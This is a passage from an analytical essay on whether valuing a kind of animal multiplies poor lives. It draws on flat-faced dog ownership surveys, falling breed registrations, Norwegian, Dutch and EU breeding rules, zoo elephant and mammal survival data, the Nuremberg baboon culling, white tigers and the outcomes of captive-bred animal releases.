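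Interviews show how owners reconcile these beliefs. *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog* (Frehner and Hartnack, 2026) reports interviews with 16 owners in Switzerland and southern Germany. One man explained that in hot weather he drives his dog to the forest in an air-conditioned car and walks it in a cooling vest, then said that the dog had no restrictions. Another owner keeps her dog indoors in front of a fan above 24 degrees. Frehner and Hartnack call the shared pattern "mine is different" reasoning and attribute it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Interviews with 16 volunteers cannot show how common this reasoning is. The owners also knew that the interviewer was a vet, which may have made them defensive about their dogs' health.

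Some owners acknowledge their dogs' disease, but their affection outweighs it. One woman in the interviews said she liked the face and knew that her dog was the product of "agony breeding", a translation of the German term for breeding that causes suffering. Several British owners wrote that their dog had health problems but that they would not change it for the world.

Fashion and looks probably explain the start of the boom better than they explain the loyalty of existing owners. In the Italian survey, 95% of owners of flat-faced dogs liked the flat face and 74% said that looks had influenced their choice, but 94% also mentioned the dog's character. When British owners explained why they would recommend their breed, they wrote mostly about how loving, loyal and funny the dogs were. Plausibly, the look and the example of other people attracted buyers, who then became attached to their dogs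 and got used to the symptoms. No survey has followed the same owners from before they bought a dog until they chose the next one, so this sequence remains a guess.

### Concern or taste?

The surveys are mixed evidence on the objection that buying a puppy is a matter of taste and has nothing to do with moral concern. Most of these owners clearly care about the dog they have. They pay for operations and plan their days around the temperature. One woman interviewed had a sick dog put down because she feared she would otherwise notice its suffering too late.

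There is less evidence that buyers gave much weight to a dog's health when they chose a breed. Sandøe and colleagues asked owners how much various factors had influenced their choice, on a scale from 1 to 5. They combined health with the breed itself and its typical behaviour, and the average for this group of factors was 3.88 among French bulldog owners and 4.10 among Cairn terrier owners. The difference is small, and the combined score does not show how much of it was due to health. In the British survey, only about 2% of comments advised against a breed because of what the dogs themselves suffer, compared with 16% that complained of how much maintenance they need. (Others did mention breathing trouble or overheating, which may reflect concern for the dog as well as inconvenience.)

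Owners say they would like healthier puppies. Of the 300 Danish owners who were likely to get another French bulldog, 79% said they would probably prefer a puppy whose parents had been through BOAS grading, in which a vet listens to a dog's breathing before and after exercise. The Danish Kennel Club had required acceptable grades from the parents of its pedigree French bulldogs since August 2023, but most buyers chose other puppies. In 2024, the club's pedigree dogs made up only 11% of the French bulldogs entered in the national registry, although some of the others may also have had graded parents.

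Care for dogs has so little effect on which dogs people buy partly because it mostly begins after the purchase. A person choosing a breed has no particular dog to worry about yet, only a type they like. Once the dog is at home, the owner can do a great deal for it but cannot change its shape. Affection for the dog may then make the owner want another of the same breed. In the British survey, each additional point on a scale of emotional closeness multiplied the odds of wanting the breed again by 2.55.

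Taste and care are also hard to separate. Almost two thirds of the Italian owners of flat-faced dogs liked an appearance that made them feel protective. If the baby schema explains part of the attraction, people buy dogs that breeders have made vulnerable partly because they want to look after them. This makes dog breeding a better precedent than chicken farming for concern that multiplies poor lives.

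However, wanting to protect one's own pet is different from giving weight to the interests of dogs in general. Someone who gave weight to those interests would have a strong reason to choose a healthier breed, and a few owners reasoned this way. One pug owner hesitated to get another because "I don't want to perpetuate a destructive standard". Owners whose dogs had been ill were also less keen to have the same breed again, although vet bills and distress may explain this as well as concern for the next dog. The boom is therefore good evidence that fondness for a kind of animal can help to produce poor lives, but weak evidence that moral concern does, because the owners who worried most about the breed's suffering were reluctant to buy another.

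None of these surveys reports what owners would have done if they could not have had a flat-faced dog, so they don't show how many of the dogs were additional. In the random Danish sample, only 5% of French bulldog owners had ruled out getting another dog, compared with 21% of Cairn terrier owners, but Cairn terrier owners may differ in other ways, such as being older. Owners who praised flat-faced dogs for needing little space or exercise might otherwise have had no dog.

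## Laws and campaigns that tried to reverse the harm

British breeders registered 54,074 French bulldogs in 2021 and 7,750 in 2025, a fall of 86%. European courts and governments have recently begun to restrict the breeding of flat-faced and disease-prone dogs. The last of the four links requires that concern for a kind fails to correct the harm, so it matters whether concern caused the fall in registrations and whether the new rules have made puppies healthier.

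### Why British registrations collapsed

The table combines figures from VetClick's *Decade Of Campaigning Sees Significant Decline In Flat-faced Dog Registrations* and from PDSA (2026), a charity that treats the pets of people who struggle to afford a vet.

| Breed | Registered in 2016 | Registered in 2025 | Change, 2016 to 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Change, early 2025 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
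| French bulldog | 21,470 | 7,750 | −64% | −44% | −37% |
| Bulldog | 7,785 | 2,711 | −65% | −30% | −34% |
| Pug | 10,408 | 834 | −92% | −37% | −43% |

The Brachycephalic Working Group, whose slogan is "stop and think before buying a flat-faced dog", credits ten years of campaigning with success, but French bulldog registrations more than doubled in the first half of that decade. The campaign may have needed time to work, or registrations might have risen even more without it, but the timing alone is poor evidence that it succeeded.

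Pugs were losing popularity before the pandemic, with registrations down 31% in the first half of 2019, according to MRCVSonline's *New figures show fall in popularity of pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs*. Some buyers may have switched to another flat-faced breed. Yearly registrations of French bulldogs rose by about 32,600 between 2016 and 2021, more than three times the number of pugs registered in 2016.

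The end of the pandemic puppy boom explains part of the later fall. Registrations of all breeds dropped by 17% in the first three quarters of 2023 (Webb, 2023, *Brachycephalic dog registration slump ‘encouraging’, but ‘more work still needed’*) and by 15% in 2025. But a general slump would leave each breed's share unchanged, and the combined share of French bulldogs, bulldogs and pugs fell from 21.1% of registrations in the first three quarters of 2021 to 7.1% in 2025. If they had kept their earlier share, breeders would have registered about 33,500 of them in 2025 instead of 11,295.

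Fashions also end without campaigns. Packer and O'Neill, in *Flat-faced, French and fashionable*, mention an American study in which booms in a breed lasted about 14 years on average before a decline. While the French bulldog was still gaining popularity, they suggested its numbers might start to fall within a decade. Its rise in Britain lasted at least from 2009 to 2021, so a fall was due. The Irish setter's crash in the United States came long before the present campaigns. But the setter's numbers fell by about 22% a year on average between 1974 and 1986, while the French bulldog's numbers in Britain have fallen by about 38% a year, so something may have hastened the bulldog's decline.

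### The same breed in the United States

The French bulldog was the most popular breed in the United States in 2025 for the fourth year running, according to the American Kennel Club. Yet its registrations had halved. The club registered 108,000 French bulldogs in 2022 and nearly 98,500 in 2023 (Fortune, 2024), and nearly 74,500 in 2024 (Brookings Register, *French bulldog still top US breed, but is another gaining momentum?*, 2025).

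Peltz (2026), in the Associated Press report *Dachshunds and social media*, gives a figure of about 54,000 for 2025 and describes it as half the number in 2023, but it is half the number in 2022. The mistake probably arose because the club announces each year's figures the following spring.

A breed can stay in first place while its registrations fall if its rivals' registrations fall too. Labradors, in second place, had 58,500 registrations in 2024 and must have had fewer than the French bulldog's total of about 54,000 in 2025.

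Three years after its peak, the breed's yearly registrations had fallen by 50% in the United States and about 74% in Britain. The American fall suggests that fashion caused much of the decline. PETA, an animal rights group, sued the American Kennel Club over its breed standards in 2025, too late to have started the decline. The steeper British fall would be expected if the campaigns there made a difference, but the two countries differ in other ways, and Americans have also heard about the health of flat-faced dogs. To explain the decline, the American club's spokesperson said that booms come and go and that some breeders may choose not to register their puppies.

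### Dogs outside the registry

Unregistered breeding could make the British fall look bigger than it was. In VetClick's report, Elizabeth Mullineaux of the British Veterinary Association warns that many flat-faced dogs are unregistered or come from abroad. In *The canine welfare, public health and environmental impact of systemic under-regulation* (2025), Ross, McMillan and colleagues write that the puppy trade has moved almost entirely online, where buyers can rarely trace a seller. They note that an on-the-spot fine of up to £5,000 may be less than the price of two French bulldog puppies in 2021.

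Breeders registering a smaller share of French bulldog puppies would explain the whole fall in registrations only if that share had dropped by 86%, for example from 50% to 7%. That seems unlikely in four years, but a smaller drop is plausible. If the share fell from 50% to 25%, the number of puppies born would have fallen by 71%, from about 108,000 to 31,000.

PDSA had 335 French bulldog patients in 2012 and over 33,000 in 2025. Its count could rise while registrations fell because the charity counts living patients of all ages and the registry counts only new dogs. If every French bulldog lived for ten years, close to the breed's median lifespan, the number alive would keep growing until yearly births fell below their level of ten years earlier. Breeders registered about 14,600 in 2015, so by this rough estimate the population of registered French bulldogs started shrinking only around 2025.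 PDSA's figure also depends on who can use its clinics.

Most likely, a fashion ended and the campaigns sped up its end by an amount nobody can measure. But the correction came late, and many dogs born at the peak will live into the 2030s and need more treatment as they age.

### Two breeds before the Norwegian courts

The Norwegian Society for Protection of Animals, an animal welfare charity, complained to the food safety authority about a dog show in 2018, but inspections of several breeders led to no action. It then sued the national kennel club, two breed clubs and six breeders to stop the breeding of Cavalier King Charles spaniels and English bulldogs. It argued that breeding either breed broke section 25 of the Animal Welfare Act, which forbids breeding that impairs animals' physical or mental functions or reduces their ability to behave naturally.

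The charity won on both breeds in Oslo District Court in January 2022. That November, the appeal court upheld the decision on Cavaliers but allowed bulldog breeding. The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-1901-A* (2023) upheld both rulings, with two of the five judges dissenting on Cavaliers.

The majority accepted that at least 15% of Cavaliers develop a painful form of the breed's skull defect or of syringomyelia. In a 2023 survey, scans showed spinal cord cavities in about 62% of 89 Norwegian breeding dogs, which were presumably among the healthiest. The clubs replied that they now required scans and a minimum breeding age of three. But Paul Mandigers, a Dutch veterinary neurologist, testified that progress would take decades at the pace of similar selection in England. The majority decided that it had to judge the breeding by its present results and that the case was not borderline.

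The court came close to ruling against bulldog breeding too. About 20% of tested Norwegian bulldogs had moderate or severe BOAS, and 66% of recent litters were born wholly or partly by Caesarean. The court thought this level of breathing disease exceeded what the law allows, but it permitted breeding under the club's new rules because it expected a marked improvement soon. If that does not happen, a later court may decide differently.

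The dissenting judges thought parliament had never meant a general clause to outlaw long-established breeds, and that the government should set such limits through detailed regulations.

The majority asked how many puppies would suffer because of the way people breed them, and none of the judges had to decide whether a Cavalier in pain would have been better off never being born. This approach largely avoids the non-identity problem, much as Palmer's impersonal view does.

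The effect of the case is harder to judge. According to the Norwegian Kennel Club's *English Bulldogs can still be bred*, the court's conditions matched what the club already required, so nothing would change in practice for organised bulldog breeding. Of the Norwegian bulldogs tested from 2019 to 2021, 20% had moderate or severe BOAS. The figure was the same for 2019 to 2023, but the stricter breeding rules began only in August 2023. The Cavalier ruling concerns breeding, so it does not stop a family from buying a puppy abroad, and about half of Norwegian dogs are not in the kennel club's registry.

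The case also shows that people who value a breed can be divided about correcting its problems. The kennel club itself approached the authorities in 2015 about breeds with breathing problems, yet it fought the lawsuit through three courts, and a binding decision came only because an outside organisation pursued one.

### A minimum muzzle length

A Dutch law of 2014 prohibits breeding from animals whose features may harm their offspring, and in 2019 the government added guidelines on muzzle length, as the campaign group Dier&Recht explains. Utrecht University's *Scoring form for short-snouted dogs* lists the resulting criteria, including adequate nostrils, no abnormal breathing sounds at rest, and a craniofacial ratio of at least 0.3, meaning a muzzle at least 30% as long as the rest of the skull.

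The limit is close to a ban on the most extreme breeds. *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits* (Ilska, McDonnell and Ladlow, 2026) cites average ratios of 0.16 for French bulldogs and 0.11 for pugs, each with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the ratios follow a bell curve, about one French bulldog in 4,000 and practically no pugs would pass.

Raad van Beheer, the Dutch kennel club, accepted almost all the criteria but objected to this one, arguing that it would make some breeds impossible to continue and was a doubtful predictor of disease. The minister rejected the club's alternative plan, and from 18 May 2020 the club could issue pedigrees only to puppies whose parents met the criteria, according to DogWellNet.

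Ilska and colleagues agree that the ratio predicts BOAS poorly within these breeds. But nearly all the dogs in their study have very short muzzles, so the ratio varies too little to predict much. It can still distinguish pugs from spaniels, even if it can't distinguish one pug from another. The Dutch limit is therefore a poor way to choose the healthiest pug, but it makes more sense as a way to move breeders towards longer-faced dogs.

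*Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland* describes Dutch breeding of flat-faced dogs as having "practically ceased". That may be true of breeders who follow the kennel club's rules, but the statement does not show how many puppies other breeders produce or import. Dier&Recht reports that the kennel club began issuing certificates in place of pedigrees, so buyers could still get a document for a puppy that failed the standard.

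### The European regulation of 2026

The European Union now has a common rule against breeding dogs and cats for extreme traits that harm them. Parliament approved it by 558 votes to 35 in April 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability* (2026), and the member states adopted it in May. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *On the welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability* (2026), is dated 17 June 2026.

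The regulation prohibits breeders who sell or give away puppies from using dogs with "excessive conformational traits" that carry a high risk of harming the dogs or their offspring. If a dog might have such a trait, a vet or a qualified person working under one must assess the dog before breeding. The rule covers even households that produce only one or two litters a year. The regulation also bars dogs with excessive traits from shows and prohibits most matings between close relatives.

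The regulation does not yet define what makes a trait excessive. The European Commission has until 30 June 2030 to do so, and until 2036 to list the harmful genotypes that breeders must avoid. The Commission must consider social and economic effects as well as scientific advice, so breeders of popular dogs can argue for lenient limits. The regulation is too recent to have had a measurable effect on dogs' health.

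The preamble attributes the growing number of pets to "the strong attachment of Union citizens to those animals" and describes rising demand as a cause of illegal trade and poor breeding conditions. European legislators have thus accepted something like the first three links and are trying to break the fourth.

### Selecting dogs that breathe better

BOAS grading, which tests a dog's breathing before and after exercise, is meant to improve a breed without changing its look. In the British scheme, launched in 2019, dogs trot for three minutes. Grade 0 means no abnormal noise and grade 1 means mild noise. Grade 2 dogs struggle after exercise, and grade 3 dogs have laboured breathing even at rest and may turn blue or faint. The scheme treats grades 0 and 1 as healthy. Jane Ladlow, who researches the disorder at Cambridge, defended that boundary in the Norwegian case, but Rowena Packer of the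 Royal Veterinary College considered grade 1 a problem too.

Grading can work only if breathing is partly inherited. Ilska and colleagues analysed 4,301 gradings and estimated the heritability of the grade at between 0.21 and 0.49 in the three breeds. Heritability is the share of the variation between dogs that comes from genetic differences they pass on to their puppies. (Ilska works for the Royal Kennel Club, as the Kennel Club is now called, which runs the scheme with Cambridge.)

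A standard formula predicts that the change from selection in one generation equals the heritability multiplied by the difference between the chosen parents and the average dog. In a 2022 British sample of more than 700 bulldogs, 33% had grade 0, 49% grade 1 and 18% grade 2 or 3. If the underlying risk follows a bell curve and heritability is 0.35, excluding grades 2 and 3 from breeding would reduce the share of affected dogs from 18% to about 15% in one generation. Breeding only from grade 0 would reduce it to about 10%, but breeders would lose two thirds of their breeding dogs, and a smaller pool increases inbreeding, which also worried the Norwegian court.

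The measured trend looks better than the formula predicts. Moderate or severe BOAS affected 44% of 66 British bulldogs in a 2016 survey and 51% of 201 in 2017, compared with 18% in 2022. But Ladlow, who presented the 2022 figures, said that breeders probably bring their better dogs for testing. Some dogs may also have had surgery beforehand. Ilska and colleagues found moderate or severe BOAS in 15.6% of gradings of French bulldogs, whereas *Mapping of initiatives to prevent inherited diseases and exaggerated phenotypes in dogs* mentions a Danish study in which more than 40% had serious breathing problems.

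Few breeders have their dogs tested. About 1% of registered British bulldogs born in the period had a grade, and the share was even lower for French bulldogs and pugs. Testing was much more common among dogs from show lines, reaching 19% of French bulldogs whose parents and grandparents had all succeeded at shows. But about 95% of registered French bulldogs had no parent or grandparent that had succeeded at shows, and more than half had a coat colour outside the breed standard. So the most careful selection happens in a small part of the breed, while most puppies come from breeders who serve the wider market.

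Norway's bulldog club now excludes dogs with BOAS grade 2 from breeding. But Webb reports that the Irish Kennel Club initially accepted grade 2 when it made a BOAS test compulsory for breeding from puppies registered in 2024 or later.

### Crossing with other breeds

Outcrossing means mating a dog with one of another breed, then selecting among the descendants for health and the breed's familiar look. Selecting within the breed can do little to lengthen a pug's muzzle, because nearly all pugs carry the same major gene variants for a short skull. A cross brings in other variants and also reduces inbreeding.

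The Norwegian judges thought outcrossing would reduce the Cavalier's suffering faster than selection, and noted that their ruling would not necessarily forbid it. The Cavalier club had declined an outcrossing project in 2018, although the kennel club's experts had asked for one. A pilot began only in 2023, after the Cavalier club had lost in two courts.

Proschowsky, Arendt and colleagues (2025), in *A new future for dog breeding*, recommend that kennel clubs reopen their breed registries. The British club let outside dogs into some breeds until the 1950s and did not fully close its registry until 1971. Proschowsky and colleagues also warn that deliberate crosses such as goldendoodles have health and behaviour problems. A cross helps only if breeders choose healthy parents and keep selecting for health. The case for outcrossing still relies more on genetics and expert opinion than on measured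 falls in disease.

Outcrossing may give families a dog they would love just as much, but it gives up the breed purity that many enthusiasts want to preserve. The fate of the Norwegian proposal suggests that attachment to purity can delay a correction even among people who care about the dogs' health.

### Neutering and the fall in shelter killing

Concern for animals has also led people to prevent births on a large scale. From the 1970s, American charities, vets and city governments promoted neutering because shelters were killing so many unwanted dogs and cats. The Humane Society of the United States estimated that shelters killed about 13.5 million in 1973, roughly a fifth of all the dogs and cats in the country. The ASPCA, another national charity, estimated about 2.6 million in 2011 and 920,000 in 2019. The figures are rough because many shelters did not report, but a fall of more than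 90% is too large to be a counting error.

Neutering probably caused much of the fall in shelter killing, especially in the early decades, when it became a routine part of veterinary care. But fewer owners were also letting their dogs roam, more people were adopting from shelters, and some shelters had begun to turn animals away. If a shelter that takes in 1,000 animals a year finds homes for 600 instead of 300, it kills 400 instead of 700, even if just as many animals are born. A fall in killing is therefore weak evidence of how many births neutering prevented.

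Dogs remain common despite neutering. Peltz cites an estimate of more than 87 million dogs in the United States, far more than in the 1970s. Neutering, motivated by concern for unwanted animals, reduced one source of puppies, but demand for pets kept growing. The EU regulation warns that ineffective neutering programmes can lead to more abandonment.

Most supporters of the neutering campaigns loved dogs and cats and concluded that fewer should be born, which is a strong counterexample to the idea that concern for animals always favours larger numbers. But because the campaigns reduced accidental litters, more people may have gone to breeders for a puppy and chosen it for its face. Nobody has shown that this contributed to the boom in French bulldogs, but it could have, even if neutering prevented a great many poor lives.

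## Survival of captive-bred and released animals

Zoos usually defend breeding as a service to the species, which makes it a clearer example of valuing a kind of animal than buying a French bulldog. Zoos record births and deaths carefully, so researchers know much more about zoo animals' lifespans than about their welfare.

### Elephants in zoos

*Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared 786 female elephants kept in European zoos between 1960 and 2005 with two protected populations, the wild African elephants of Amboseli National Park in Kenya and the Asian elephants that haul timber for a company in Myanmar. The medians below leave out premature births and stillbirths.

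| Female elephants | Median lifespan in years |
|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 |
| African, Amboseli, all deaths | 35.9 |
| African, Amboseli, natural deaths only | 56.0 |
| Asian, born in zoos | 18.9 |
| Asian, born in the timber camps | 41.7 |

The true median for African elephants in zoos could be much higher than the estimate, because the 95% confidence interval starts at 16.4 years and has no upper limit. Young African elephants survived about as well in zoos as in Amboseli, but adults survived less well in zoos. Adult survival in zoos was improving, though in 2005 the risk of death was still 2.8 times the natural risk in Amboseli.

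An Asian elephant's first pregnancy had a 42% chance of producing a calf that lived to its first birthday in a zoo, compared with 83% in the timber camps. Asian elephants born in zoos also died earlier as adults than those born in the wild and brought to zoos, typically at about age three. Clubb and colleagues infer that something before birth or in early infancy did lasting harm, and they suspect stress, obesity or both. Moving an elephant to another zoo lowered its chances of survival for about four years.

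The gap between zoo-born and wild-born elephants matters most for the warning about multiplying poor lives, because breeding adds zoo-born animals. But zoos added very few. Between 1960 and 2005, an Asian female in a European zoo had on average about 0.01 daughters a year during her best breeding years, from 12 to 30. That comes to roughly 0.2 daughters over the whole period, while a population needs at least one per female to replace itself. European zoos kept up their numbers by importing elephants, which does not increase the total number of elephants.

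Later research suggests that zoo elephants now live longer. *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* (Scherer, Bingaman Lackey and colleagues, 2022) examined North American and European records going back to 1910 and found that adult survival had improved in both species. Since 1960 the improvement has been clear in African elephants and just short of statistical significance in Asian ones. Elephants under ten survived no better than in 1960. Scherer and colleagues think a herpes virus explains why fewer young Asian elephants than African ones survive.

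ZSL (2026), the charity that runs London and Whipsnade zoos, led a larger study of more than 3,000 elephants worldwide. The researchers found that life expectancy rose by up to 21% for females and 44% for males between 1960–1992 and 1992–2024. They concluded that zoo elephants now survive about as well as, or better than, elephants in Amboseli, in another Kenyan population and in the Myanmar timber camps. Species360, which holds the zoos' records, reports in *ZIMS in Research* that infant survival rose by 6–7% in African elephants but by only 1% in Asian females.

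In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Lewis objects that the African comparison counts elephants killed by people. He writes on behalf of Born Free, a charity that campaigns against keeping wild animals in captivity. Counting deaths caused by people lowers the Amboseli median in the table from 56 years to 36, so a zoo could match the lower figure and still fall far short of the higher one. The lower figure is the right benchmark for whether an elephant would live longer in Kenya as it is now, and the higher one is better for judging whether captivity suits elephants.

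Lewis also compares the zoo life expectancies of 30 to 40 years with the greatest ages that wild elephants reach, which is unfair because few elephants anywhere live that long. His evidence on infants is stronger. In the latest period, African females and Asian calves of both sexes were still less likely to reach their first birthday in zoos than in the comparison populations. He also cites a 2021 report on British zoos in which 74% of elephants had foot problems and a third showed stereotypic behaviour, meaning repetitive movements such as swaying.

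Concern seems to have corrected part of the harm here. Zoos have built bigger enclosures, softened the floors and paid more attention to which elephants live together. Scherer and colleagues think the 2008 findings may have prompted some of these changes. The RSPCA employed the lead author of the 2008 study, so part of the pressure came from outside the zoos.

### Longer lives in most other mammals

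Elephants are unusual, because most mammals studied live longer in zoos than in the wild. In *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (2016), Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues compared zoo and wild populations of 59 species and found this in 84% of them, including every carnivore. Short-lived, fast-breeding species gained most, because zoos protect them from predators, hunger and fights. Long-lived, slow-breeding species, which face few predators in the wild, gained little, and some did slightly worse.

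Tidière and colleagues used only zoo animals born long enough ago for nearly all of their generation to have died. For a species with a record age of 40 years, that meant animals born before 1983. This avoids the cohort bias that distorted early estimates of French bulldogs' lifespan, but the results for long-lived species reflect old standards of care.

They also defined longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals alive at their first birthday had died, which leaves out deaths in the first year. Suppose that 50 of every 100 cubs die in their first year in zoos, compared with 30 of every 100 in the wild, and that 90% of the survivors are dead by 18 in zoos and by 12 in the wild. By this measure the zoo animals live 50% longer, although far more of them die as cubs. Anyone counting poor lives has to include those cubs. Roller, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The historical development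 of juvenile mortality and adult longevity in zoo-kept carnivores*, examined records of 95 species from 1950 to 2019 and found that juvenile mortality had fallen.

*Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* (2023) also points to better care. It covers four species, including polar bears and bottlenose dolphins. Before 1990, these species had about the same life expectancy in captivity as in the wild, except for polar bears, which already lived longer in zoos. Captive females now live 1.65 to 3.55 times as long as wild females.

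Animals that live longer can be unhealthy or frustrated. King penguins reach a median age of about 21 in zoos and 13.5 in the wild, but *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (2026) reports that the zoo birds age faster, judging by chemical marks on their DNA that change over a lifetime. Zoo great apes also typically outlive their wild relatives, yet many are overweight, according to *Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations Confirm a High Prevalence* (2026). Tidière and colleagues note that carnivores, which all lived longer in zoos, are especially prone to abnormal behaviour there, which survival figures do not measure.

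These findings make it hard to claim that zoo breeding in general multiplies poor lives. Most zoo mammals escape the hunger and predation that Tomasik worries about in the wild. The exceptions are likely to be wide-ranging, intelligent or long-lived species, and mortality records alone are not enough to identify all of them.

### Surplus animals

Good survival can leave zoos with surplus animals, because their space is fixed. If a group of monkeys rears four young and loses one adult each year, the zoo has to find places elsewhere for three animals a year to keep the group the same size. Other zoos with the same species have the same problem. Males are often the hardest to place, since in many species one male can father all the young a group needs.

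Nuremberg Zoo in Germany reached this point with its Guinea baboons, a West African species it has kept since 1942. According to the zoo's own account, *Baboon Population Management*, it had 43 baboons by 2025 in an enclosure designed for 25, and the crowding led to more fights and bite wounds than wild baboons suffer. On 29 July 2025 the zoo killed three males and nine females. Two died under anaesthetic before staff shot the rest in transport crates. Much of the meat was fed to lions, tigers and other predators.

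The zoo had tried other solutions. It moved 16 baboons to two other zoos from 2011 onwards, but found no places for more. According to Associated Press' *German zoo faces protests after killing 12 healthy baboons*, the zoos that had taken baboons were also full. Contraception that was supposed to be temporary left females permanently infertile, and the zoo gave it up in 2018. A sanctuary in Wales came up in the public debate, but Nuremberg Zoo says it never answered the zoo's questions about space and social groups. Release was impossible because nobody runs a reintroduction project for the species and the zoo knows of no safe, suitable habitat.

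The remaining option was to stop breeding. The zoo refused because it wants a reserve population for a future release. Only 278 Guinea baboons live in the ten member zoos of Europe's main zoo association that keep them, and the wild population may have fallen by 20% in 30 years. The zoo also argues that mating and raising young are a large part of a baboon's social life, so a group without births would be worse off.

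The German Animal Welfare Federation's *Baboon killing* calls the first of these arguments inadequate, since there is no plan to return the animals to the wild and their habitat is still shrinking. The zoo concedes that no release is planned but says that without breeding there will be no animals to release later. The strength of this argument depends on how likely a release is, which neither side estimates. Even if keeping a reserve population is justified, Nuremberg did not necessarily have to breed every year, though the failure of reversible contraception made it difficult to breed only occasionally.

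The killing prompted about 800 criminal complaints, and a year later there was still no verdict, the *Walsroder Zeitung* reported in *Ein Jahr nach der Pavian-Tötung in Nürnberg* (2026). German law forbids killing a vertebrate without reasonable cause, and courts have not settled whether a lack of space is a reasonable cause. The zoo itself hopes for a trial, according to *Getötete Paviane im Nürnberger Tiergarten*.

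Some zoo researchers want to make such killing routine. The University of Zurich's *Rethinking Population Management in Zoos* summarises a 2024 policy statement by Marcus Clauss and colleagues, including Dag Encke, the director of Nuremberg Zoo. They argue that contraception deprives animals of a basic drive and leaves zoos with ageing groups that cannot sustain themselves. They propose that zoos let animals breed, kill the surplus and tell visitors why. They say one German zoo already gets up to 30% of the meat for its carnivores from its own animals.

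This proposal would create more animals and give many of them shorter lives, but it is less clear that it would create more poor lives. A young baboon that grows up in an uncrowded family group and dies instantly at three may have had a good life, much like Palmer's imaginary dogs that die at two. On the total view, a succession of such lives could be better than the lives of a few old animals on painkillers. The Nuremberg baboons, by contrast, fought in a crowded enclosure for years while the zoo looked for alternatives. The zoo says the survivors are calmer, but 26 adults remained in a space for 25 and breeding continues, so the problem will come back unless other zoos take some of the animals.

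The case therefore fits the warning. People valued a species, bred more of it than they could house, and reduced the crowding late and only by killing some of the animals. But it involved only a few dozen animals, and if the zoo had kept no baboons, it would probably have put another species in the enclosure.

### White tigers

Nuremberg's baboons were at least part of a conservation programme. White tigers have no such justification, because they are tigers with a rare coat colour, not a separate species or subspecies. In 2013, geneticists traced the colour to a change in a single pigment gene. Most captive white tigers descend from Mohan, a cub that the Maharaja of Rewa captured in central India in 1951.

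The variant is recessive, so a tiger is white only if it inherits a copy from each parent. When Mohan mated with an ordinary orange tigress, all the cubs were orange, but each carried one copy. When he mated with one of these daughters, each cub had a one-in-two chance of being white, and she produced white cubs. Since hardly any other tigers carried the variant, breeding relatives together was the quickest way to produce more white tigers.

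Inbreeding raises the chance that an animal inherits two copies of the same harmful variant. The standard measure, the inbreeding coefficient, is the probability that an animal's two copies of a gene come from the same copy in a shared ancestor. It is 25% for the cubs of a father and daughter, and it rises if their descendants also mate with relatives. Breeders of white tigers have reported early deaths and deformities such as cleft palates and curved spines. Many white tigers are also cross-eyed, but outcrossing would not cure this because it results from the lack of pigment, which disturbs how the nerves from the eyes connect to the brain.

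The colour may do little other harm, since adult white tigers once survived in the wild. A careful breeder could avoid much of the damage from inbreeding by bringing in unrelated orange tigers every few generations, but that would produce orange cubs that few visitors would pay extra to see. The case closely resembles that of pugs, because buyers and visitors admire a look, and producing it quickly is bad for the animals.

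White tigers probably replaced other captive tigers more than they added to the total, because cage space is limited. They may have added many animals at parks where visitors cuddle and photograph cubs, since a cub is small enough to handle for only a few months and the park then needs another. In 2011 the main American zoo association told its members to stop deliberately breeding for such colours. A 2022 American law banned most private ownership of big cats and most public contact with them. As with the Norwegian dogs, the correction came partly from keepers and partly from legislators.

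### What happens after release

Release is often fatal for captive animals. Swaisgood (2010), in *The conservation-welfare nexus in reintroduction programmes*, writes that many released animals die within days or weeks. He cites reviews from the 1990s suggesting that between 75% and 90% of reintroductions fail to establish a lasting population. Another review, from 2000, found little or no improvement over the previous two decades.

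Wild-caught animals are more likely to survive release than captive-bred ones. In 2008 Kristen Jule, Lisa Leaver and Stephen Lea reviewed 45 reintroductions of 17 carnivore species. Only about a third of the captive-born animals survived, a significantly lower rate than for wild-caught animals. People caused more than half of the deaths, for example by shooting the animals or hitting them with cars. Captive-born carnivores were particularly likely to starve, fall ill or fail to avoid predators and rivals.

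A systematic review in 2013 covered 199 recent projects that released mammals, birds, reptiles or amphibians. The reviewers found potential welfare problems in 67% of the projects. Among the most common were the death of more than half the animals, disease, conflict with people, and animals that dispersed or vanished. Only 6% of the projects explicitly mentioned welfare.

The last figure makes the projects seem less caring than they were, because 79% took steps to support the animals, most often with a pen at the release site or extra food and water. The 67% is harder to interpret, because some of these problems may have involved little suffering. An animal that disperses, for example, may have found somewhere better. But projects can report only what they look for. More than 70% monitored survival, while 18% assessed body condition and 2%, about four projects, measured stress. If a released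 animal starved for a month before its radio signal stopped, most reports would record only that it had died or gone missing.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which sets the standards most projects follow, stated in its 1998 guidelines that the welfare of animals for release was "of paramount concern", though Swaisgood notes that this was the document's only mention of welfare. Under its 2013 guidelines, projects should make every effort to reduce stress and suffering and plan in advance how to stop if a release goes wrong. The 2013 guidelines are voluntary, and most of the projects in the review predate them.

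### Why captive-bred animals die

Even a wild animal is at a disadvantage when people move it. In its old home, Swaisgood writes, it knew where to find food in each season, where predators hid, and which neighbours it could ignore. After being trapped and transported, it has to learn all this again under stress, which impairs learning. A captive-bred animal never had such knowledge of any wild place.

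A captive-bred animal may also lack the right temperament. Captive-reared weasels are less timid than wild ones, so predators see them more easily. In one release of captive swift foxes, a small North American species, the foxes that had most readily approached unfamiliar objects in captivity were more likely to die within six months. These bold foxes travelled further, which probably exposed them to more roads and predators. Dispersal is therefore dangerous, and it is also one reason projects lose track of animals.

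Some of these differences are inherited. Keepers try to save every animal, including those too tame or clumsy to survive in the wild, so over several generations the captive population can lose traits that wild animals need. Swaisgood points out that preserving those traits means letting some captive animals fare worse than others.

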